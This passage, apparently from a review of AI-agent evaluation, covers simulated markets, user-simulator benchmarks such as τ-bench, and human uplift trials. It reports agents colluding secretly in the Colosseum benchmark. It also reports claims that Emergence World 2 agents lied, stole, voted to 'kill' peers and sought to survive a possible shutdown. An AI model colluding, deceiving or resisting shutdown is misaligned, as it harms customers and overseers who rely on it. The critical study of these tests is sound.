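The Arena scores the selling agents by their bank balances, so it doesn't measure what customers lose. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which AI agents represent synthetic consumers and businesses. The consumers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, possibly negotiate, and pay, while the businesses' agents respond. Other researchers can use the software to test different market rules.

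Magentic Marketplace can test for failures that the pricing game by Fish and colleagues cannot. Buyers in that game follow a formula, so sellers cannot mislead them. In Magentic Marketplace, a consumer's agent might believe a false claim or favour some businesses unfairly. The market was designed to measure vulnerability to manipulation and bias as well as economic gains.

To detect collusion, however, a tester has to measure what each side gains as well as the total. Suppose the furniture shop would pay up to $200 for a table that costs a supplier $100. A sale at any price between those amounts creates $100 of value. The shop keeps $90 of that value if the price is $110, but only $10 if the price is $190. If suppliers' agents fixed the price at $190 and the shop still bought the table, the total gain would still be $100.

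### Collusion in words and in actions

Agents can agree to collude without acting on it, or act together without sending any incriminating message. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures collusion in messages and in actions separately. The benchmark gives agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving supplies between hospitals, and checks whether some of them secretly act in their own interest. The task is cooperative but becomes mixed-motive if a few agents form a coalition.

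To measure actions, the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The coalition's advantage is

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

If the two members of a coalition could each have earned 1 point more and the other agents 4 points more, the coalition's advantage is 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

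In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They tested 19 models, each under ten different starting conditions, and compared the results with runs without the channel. The rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19), so the channel had no detectable effect on actions.

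The paper's abstract says that most models showed a tendency to collude under this test. That claim is too strong for actions, because the advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is close to the half expected by chance. A larger follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini did find an effect on actions, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

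The rise in collusive talk could also have an innocent explanation, since two agents with an extra channel can exchange more messages. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication. In one of their example messages from these runs, an agent tells another which job it will take so that they don't both choose it. This is ordinary teamwork, though it could disadvantage an agent left out of the conversation. A second comparison, with an extra channel that all the agents could read, would help to separate the two effects.

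When the researchers explicitly told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. The result also depended on the coalition's members. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while departments acting without it often could not. For the furniture shop, this would be a reason to watch the agent that controls payments more closely than the one that answers questions about opening hours. Nakamura and colleagues also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records reduced collusion, though an audit of messages would not catch agents that coordinate through prices alone.

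### Simulated worlds

Some experiments place agents in an artificial society instead of giving them a single task. The startup Emergence announced the results of one, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that the company ran seven identical worlds for 16 days, each with different models, and introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Agents reportedly lied and stole, voted to "kill" another agent after accepting false information, and looked for ways to survive when they believed that people might shut the experiment down.

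These are a company's claims, and the published accounts include little to check them against. Barkley mentions no paper, dataset or transcripts, and doesn't say how often any of this happened. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) refers to eight simulations rather than seven. One 16-day trial per world would make it hard to tell a model's tendencies from chance, because an early lie can change everything that follows. The shocks were also part of the design, so the results provide little evidence of how agents behave in calmer conditions. For now, Emergence World 2 can suggest failures for others to test, but it is poor evidence of how common they are.

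### Whether simulated conduct predicts real conduct

Critics of these experiments argue that the agents may just be playing a game. Under the Vending-Bench instructions, a model must do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. Bluffing is acceptable in poker and in the board game Diplomacy, and a model that breaks a price agreement between imaginary vending machines may never break one when a real customer's money is at stake. TechRepublic likewise warned that the Opus 5 result does not prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

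One reply is that an honest model should not fix prices or deceive suppliers even when instructed to, since a real shop owner might give an agent similar instructions. Another is that the excuse works only if the model can reliably tell a game from reality. An agent running a real business also receives text and tool results, and a model that mistook a live shop for a simulation could do real harm. Both replies are reasonable grounds for paying attention to simulated misconduct, but neither shows how often it would occur outside a simulation.

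Tests could also understate how often agents misbehave, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in use. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic for this reason, but did not measure whether the models recognised them as tests. In their benchmark survey, Li and colleagues also suggested that artificial settings can make agents look too safe. A game that rewards ruthlessness may instead make agents look less safe than they are, so no single correction can turn simulated rates into real ones.

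The experiments also differ in how much they depend on role-play. Anthropic's agents with incompatible instructions had an ordinary programming job and real software tools, and were not encouraged to compete. The company had also seen similar behaviour in deployment. The result is therefore more relevant to real work than an agent's behaviour in a contest to make the most money. The pricing experiments fall between the two, because setting a profitable price is a normal business task but the simulated markets leave out most of what a real seller would know.

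Researchers could test the effect of role-play by giving agents the same conflict with and without signs that it is a simulation. They could also compare simulated businesses with real ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines that AI agents run. But one agent or team runs all the machines at each location, so these businesses can't be compared directly with the rival sellers in the Arena.

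## Tests in which a model plays the user

A company that changes its customer-service agent every week can't recruit several hundred customers to try each new version, so many developers have a second language model play the customer instead. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this saves. In the study, 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine AI assistants, each lasting more than 20 minutes, to solve a maths problem or write a document. A maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the best simulated user. A document-writing conversation cost $6.50 and $0.10 respectively.

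Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat. In 35% of pairs of people who took the same maths problem to the same assistant, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. The same assistant can therefore score differently with a new group of people. A simulated user's wording varies from run to run too, but a developer can give it identical instructions every time.

### One task from start to finish

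*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is among the best-known tests of this kind. It comes from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent doesn't see these instructions, but it has the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders.

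Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Requesting the return changes the order's status and rules out the exchange, so the agent has to notice the conflict before it acts. In a successful conversation, it would find the order, tell the customer that she must choose and that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and return the bottle once she agrees.

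When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state. The agent passes if it has returned the bottle to the right credit card, changed nothing else and mentioned both "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct return with one amount missing scores 0. The check is fast and ignores differences in wording. But as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei first would break the policy and could still pass, because the database would look the same.

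### Succeeding every time

A shop meets the same problem many times, so an agent that usually handles it correctly may still fail a lot of customers. Yao and colleagues therefore run each task repeatedly and report pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of four successes in four is

0.8⁴ = 0.4096,

or about 41%. For eight attempts it is 17%. To estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs, they calculate

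C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and then average over the tasks.

If every task were equally hard, an agent that solves 80% of tasks per attempt would solve about 41% in all four attempts (pass^4). If it always solved the same 80% of tasks and never solved the others, pass^4 would also be 80%. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks per attempt and roughly 25% in all eight attempts. With equally hard tasks, it would have solved only 0.61⁸, or about 2%, in all eight, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. A developer can compare the two scores to see whether failures are concentrated in a few hard tasks or could happen on any task.

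### A user who can act

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the user also has tools. For example, a customer's mobile data might fail both because her account lacks roaming and because her phone is in airplane mode. The agent can change the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the agent has to tell her what to check and press. At the end, a program tests whether the simulated phone works.

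Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks with no user and let the agent operate the phone itself. Success rates were around 20 percentage points higher than when the agent had to guide a user. The repairs were the same in both cases, so the gap measures the difficulty of working through the user.

The simulated phone also made the simulated user more accurate, because the model could check what was on the screen instead of inventing it. The simulated user made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, including critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in retail. If every critical error ruined the attempt, even a perfect retail agent would succeed in only 88% of attempts, and would succeed in all four of four attempts only 60% of the time. Some failures that appear to be the agent's may therefore be caused by the simulated user.

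Agents now complete nearly all of the telecom tasks. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 99.3% and GPT-5.4 98.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores. Scores this high leave almost no room to compare newer models, and they suggest that simulated users now seldom cause a telecom task to fail. A high telecom score doesn't guarantee high scores in other domains. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on TauBench V2* listed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in April 2026 with 95% on telecom but 66% on airline tasks and 62.6% on retail.

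### The same tasks with real people

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people but kept the tasks, the agent and the automatic check. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each participant tried four tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

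The researchers sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%. They then calculated a calibration error,

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A low error means that simulated results predict human ones well.

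| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was 50%, almost the same as the average for speakers of Standard American English, but the calibration error for that group was 11.7 points. Two averages can match despite such errors because the errors on easy and hard tasks cancel out.

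Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard. This pattern may be partly due to how they sorted the tasks. An agent that truly solves a task 30% of the time will fail five times in a row in 17% of cases (0.7⁵), which puts the task in the 0% level. The agent would probably have scored above 0% on such tasks in a second set of simulated runs too. When the researchers slightly changed the simulated user's instructions and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. The calibration errors are therefore probably too high, but measuring by how much would require a new set of simulated runs.

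That problem doesn't affect the success rates with people, which differed by dialect even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 or over, the gap was nearly 19 points, although only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with one standard simulated customer would not have shown these gaps. The study recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were too small to rule out chance.

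The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people in the United States play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable, though the typical gap was smaller. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

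The transcripts help explain the higher scores. One human customer, when asked for his details, typed only his name and postcode, later said he wasn't sure which order he meant, and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and finished in three turns. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. On maths questions, the simplest simulated users in *KnowSim* (2026) stopped after an average of 3.1 turns because they quickly said they were satisfied, while people took 8.6.

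People also disagreed with the automatic check. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record, and the check accepts only one outcome. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks.

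Participants in both studies were playing a role, with no real refund at stake. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the person hadn't played the role well enough. Real customers may be more impatient and careless than the people in these results, in which case the true gap is wider.

### Whether agents keep their order

Developers often care more about which of two agents is better than about an agent's exact success rate. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether tests with simulated users correctly identify the better agent, because the people in each study dealt with only one agent.

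Dou and colleagues had people rate nine assistants. They compared these ratings with ratings from simulated conversations, grouping both by assistant and by difficulty level or document type. With basic simulated users, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulated user received a profile of a real participant, including details such as message length and how the person gave feedback.

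This is the best evidence here that simulated users can compare systems, but it has two weaknesses. People rated the assistants similarly for documents, except for two weak ones, so the correlation may mainly show that simulated users can spot a weak assistant. The profiles also came from the human conversations that the simulation was supposed to predict. If a person grew irritable with a poor assistant, their profile could describe them as irritable, which would then lower that assistant's simulated rating.

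In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users to test whether existing methods for judging simulators would detect them. One fault turned dissatisfaction with the original agent into a permanent trait. Others made the user approve broken work, forget requirements or favour one agent by excusing its mistakes. Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

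This kind of favouritism could arise by accident, since earlier research found that models sometimes prefer their own output. Dou and colleagues saw no sign of it in the five models they tested as raters, but those models judged finished work and conversations rather than playing a user and deciding what to say next.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a new set of measures that caught all ten faults, but the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, which makes the result less impressive. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real work sessions is more informative. SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to the reference ranking of agents, while the team's own simulator was best at preserving users' goals, requirements and manner. A simulated user that resembles people more closely is therefore not always better at ranking agents. The reference ranking relied on a language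 model's interpretation of real users' reactions, and the same model labelled the simulated reactions, so its mistakes could affect both rankings.

### Comparing versions and finding faults

A simulated user can be useful even if its scores are wrong. Let h₁ and h₂ be the success rates of two versions of an agent with people, and let b₁ and b₂ be the amounts by which simulation overstates them. The simulated difference is

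(h₂ − h₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

If simulation inflates both versions' scores by the same amount, the comparison between them is still correct. This is plausible when the change has little to do with the customer, such as a repair to the tool that issues refunds.

The assumption that simulated users overstate both versions' success equally is less plausible when the change affects the conversation. Suppose the furniture shop's current agent asks customers to confirm their order number, and a new version skips the question. With simulated customers, who always give the right number, the new version succeeds 82% of the time and the old one 80%. Real customers sometimes copy a number from an old email, and with them the new version succeeds only 60% of the time and the old one 66%. The simulation overstates the old version's success by 14 points and the new version's by 22, which is enough to reverse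 their order. At SimulatorArena's maths rates, the shop could run 59 simulated conversations for the price of one human conversation, but running more would only make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

Simulated users can be less realistic when the goal is to find faults. If a simulated customer talks the agent into a refund that needed the supervisor's approval, someone can read the transcript, check that a real customer could have said the same things, however atypical, and fix the fault. A test that finds no faults is much less informative, because simulated users don't make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each type and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who read only the simulated failures would see too few customers who misunderstood or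 left something out.

A developer who relies on simulation to compare agents also needs people to try at least two of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulated user and another to test it.

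The smaller set still has to include about 330 human conversations per version to give a tester an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 64% and 74% at the usual 5% significance level. At $5.33 each, these conversations cost roughly $1,800 per version, which a company could afford for a major release but perhaps not for every weekly change.

An easier first check is to test the simulated user on systems whose quality ranking is already known. *ConvApparel* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with people who used either a deliberately good or a deliberately bad recommendation system. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) describes a similar method for search, where a simulator must reproduce the expected pattern of results across a set of known systems. A simulated user that fails such a check is useless for comparing systems, but one that passes may still be unable to distinguish two versions of similar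 quality.

Agreement among several simulated users cannot replace human evidence, because the models can all misrepresent customer behavior in the same way. *Wrong Together* (2026), a paper on simulated survey answers, likewise distinguishes agreement from validity and argues that any correction to simulated results also needs checking against human evidence.

Attempts to make a simulated user more realistic can reduce its resemblance to real users. Seshadri and colleagues told theirs to be less polite, which brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerians. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told one to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Scores also depend on which model plays the user. On the same 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent had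 a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switches to a newer model for the customer therefore has to repeat the validation, and can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

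## Controlled trials with human users

Simulated conversations can't show how much a real person gains from an AI system, because the gain depends on what that person would have done without it. Researchers measure this gain with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign some participants to use the system, give the others only the tools people would normally have, such as a search engine, and compare the results. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in skill, motivation and even traits nobody recorded, so a large difference in results probably comes from the system.

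Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a system differ from people who don't. If the furniture shop let customers choose between its agent and a phone line, those with simple complaints might prefer the agent. A higher success rate among the agent's users would then be weak evidence that the agent had helped.

### Why the system should also work alone

A trial with two groups can't test for complementarity, because it leaves out the system working alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the system alone, and people with the system. Their framework concerns harmful uses, such as planning a biological attack, but the design suits any task that a system can do by itself. With h, a and j as the results for the person, the system and the two together, they define an uplift ratio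 and a synergy ratio:

U = j / h and S = j / max(h, a).

If U is above 1, the system helped. If S is above 1, the pair was complementary.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the two ratios lead to different conclusions. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the system was equally accurate on both.

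| Task | Person alone | System alone | Together | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The system raised people's accuracy by 14 points for hotel reviews and by 9 for birds, but a website that wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better to use the system alone. Without the system-alone results, the system would have seemed more useful for hotel reviews than for birds. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

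"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the system, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the system, pairs beat both by 0.46, but when the system was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54.

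The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. If a person and a system are about equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the pair has to beat that higher score. This matters less when one is much better than the other. The experiments also varied little in how people and systems worked together. In more than 95% of cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each in advance.

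Most of these experiments tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI, and AI agents update it as new papers appear. It draws on 420 papers and finds the same pattern: human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so there is no good evidence that pairs have got worse.

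That conclusion depends on only 54 of the 451 experiments (12%), the ones that tested the system alone, and they may differ from the rest. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers. A checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of a sample of decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were equally small.

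People might also do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the studies neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. There was tentative evidence that human–AI pairs did better in studies that gave this feedback, especially when the system also explained its advice. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. But the studies differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the feedback could show that it caused the improvement.

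### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read short descriptions of someone with a common illness and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

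Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which did not use the models, chose the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

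The transcripts show that part of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. The table shows how often each model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full description | Talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that scored lowest alone scored highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a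 dark room.

Participants also dropped correct suggestions when deciding what to believe, naming a relevant condition in only about half as many cases as the models had. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

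A patient could not have achieved the 94.9% by leaving the decision to the model. Unlike a website that passes a hotel review straight to a classifier, a patient has to describe her own symptoms, and few patients would write a case history as complete as one edited by three doctors. The scoring may also have favoured the models, because one correct condition was enough and a longer list is more likely to contain one. The gap in choosing an action, about 56% against 44%, is a fairer measure because each answer could contain only one choice.

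Other tests would not have predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial, and simulated patients did better than real participants. However, the participants were not ill, and fear or pain might change how people describe symptoms and respond to advice.

### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested people who were already experts, unlike the members of the public in the medical trial, who had to rely on the model for knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 software developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether a developer could use AI for each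 task, which made it possible to compare the same developers with and without AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers calculated the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The result was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, this means that AI raised the time to 119 minutes while the developers thought it had cut it to 80. Experts in economics and machine learning also expected large savings, of 39% and 38%.

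A company that only asked its developers would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who still reported large gains. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

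The slowdown came from an unusual setting. The developers worked on projects they knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They did not claim that AI slowed down developers in general. The trial also did not test AI agents working alone, so it could not show whether an agent could have finished some of the tasks without the developer.

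METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. METR still thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier.

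The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI might save the most time, and METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

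Selection may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks because random assignment might have required doing them without AI. If others did the same, the true slowdown in early 2025 may have been smaller than 19%. Selection less easily explains the finding that people misjudge their own speed, because developers made their estimates about the tasks they had submitted.

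METR is considering designs that would reduce the problem. For example, researchers could set the tasks so that developers cannot hold any back, but the work would be less like the developers' own. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also stop developers from choosing tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

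### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial can also find no difference because it has too few participants or too few successes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

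The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the language-model group would have made the completion rates almost identical.

The models may still have had an effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would be an increase from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction and a large increase.

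To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. But they planned this analysis after the trial, and the results are also consistent with no effect or a lower chance of success.

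Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. A trial that recorded only final success would have missed this progress.

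The trial gives better evidence against very large effects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter (its example is a fivefold increase) and including enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A fivefold increase would have raised completion to about 33%, which this trial would almost certainly have detected. The paper also recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether all plausible effects lie within limits set beforehand. By that method, Hong and colleagues could reject a fivefold increase but not a twofold one. Whether a twofold increase is acceptable depends on how much harm one additional success could do.

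*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for a statistical conclusion. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports collecting such detail. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a physical technique. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. But a regulator cannot learn from a description whether AI doubled the success rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, takes a more practical approach and asks researchers to state clearly what a small study does and doesn't have the statistical power to show.

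### When people clearly did better

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another trial of beginners in biology, found a large benefit from language models. Participants worked on a computer with either internet access alone or internet access and language models. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. The paper describes participants with the models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

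The gain was largest on a coding task, where people averaged 0.778 with the models and 0.167 without them. On one set of long virology questions, people with the models scored slightly lower (0.534 against 0.582), but the difference could be due to chance. On several sets of tasks, people with the models came close to the score of the models alone or exceeded it.

These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. On a computer-based task, a participant can sometimes submit the model's answer with few changes, while a participant in a laboratory also has to do physical work, such as keeping cells alive. The system-alone condition helps to show how much the person contributed to a computer-based result, but the laboratory trial had no such condition because a language model can't do the physical work. The two trials also used different tasks and scoring, so the physical work may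 explain only part of the difference in results.

### Results that go out of date

The main objection to these trials is that the models change before the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the paper in February 2026. Hong and colleagues published within six months, but OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while their participants were still working. The researchers added both models to the trial, so participants used different models at different times.

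Some findings go out of date faster than others. The success rate of GPT-4o users in 2024 is a poor estimate for users of a 2026 model. The reasons for that rate may last longer, since a patient can leave out an important symptom whatever model she uses. But a newer model might ask her about it, so researchers would have to test whether the problem remains. In the software trials, METR found a slowdown in early 2025 but considered a speedup likely by early 2026. The general pattern in the meta-analyses has been more stable.

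Researchers could get results sooner by keeping a standing panel of participants ready to test each new model. This would save recruitment time and let researchers compare the same people across generations of models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for funders to pay for studies that follow users this way. METR has taken some steps toward this. Ten developers returned for its second trial, and it wants to survey the same technical workers again.

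A panel would not solve the problem of people refusing to work without AI, and METR expects trials to become more expensive as work without AI takes relatively longer. Researchers could instead compare each new model with the previous one. People would be less likely to refuse, but the trial would measure the gain from the upgrade rather than the gain over people working without AI. Panel members would also become practised at the tests, so they might perform differently from new users.

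Reusable protocols could save time too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers general guidance, but a protocol for a particular use would also include the tasks, the scoring and the control group. Data collection for the medical trial took less than eight weeks, so a team that reused its scenarios could test a new model and release the results within a few months. The scenarios would eventually need replacing, because models may learn published ones during training.

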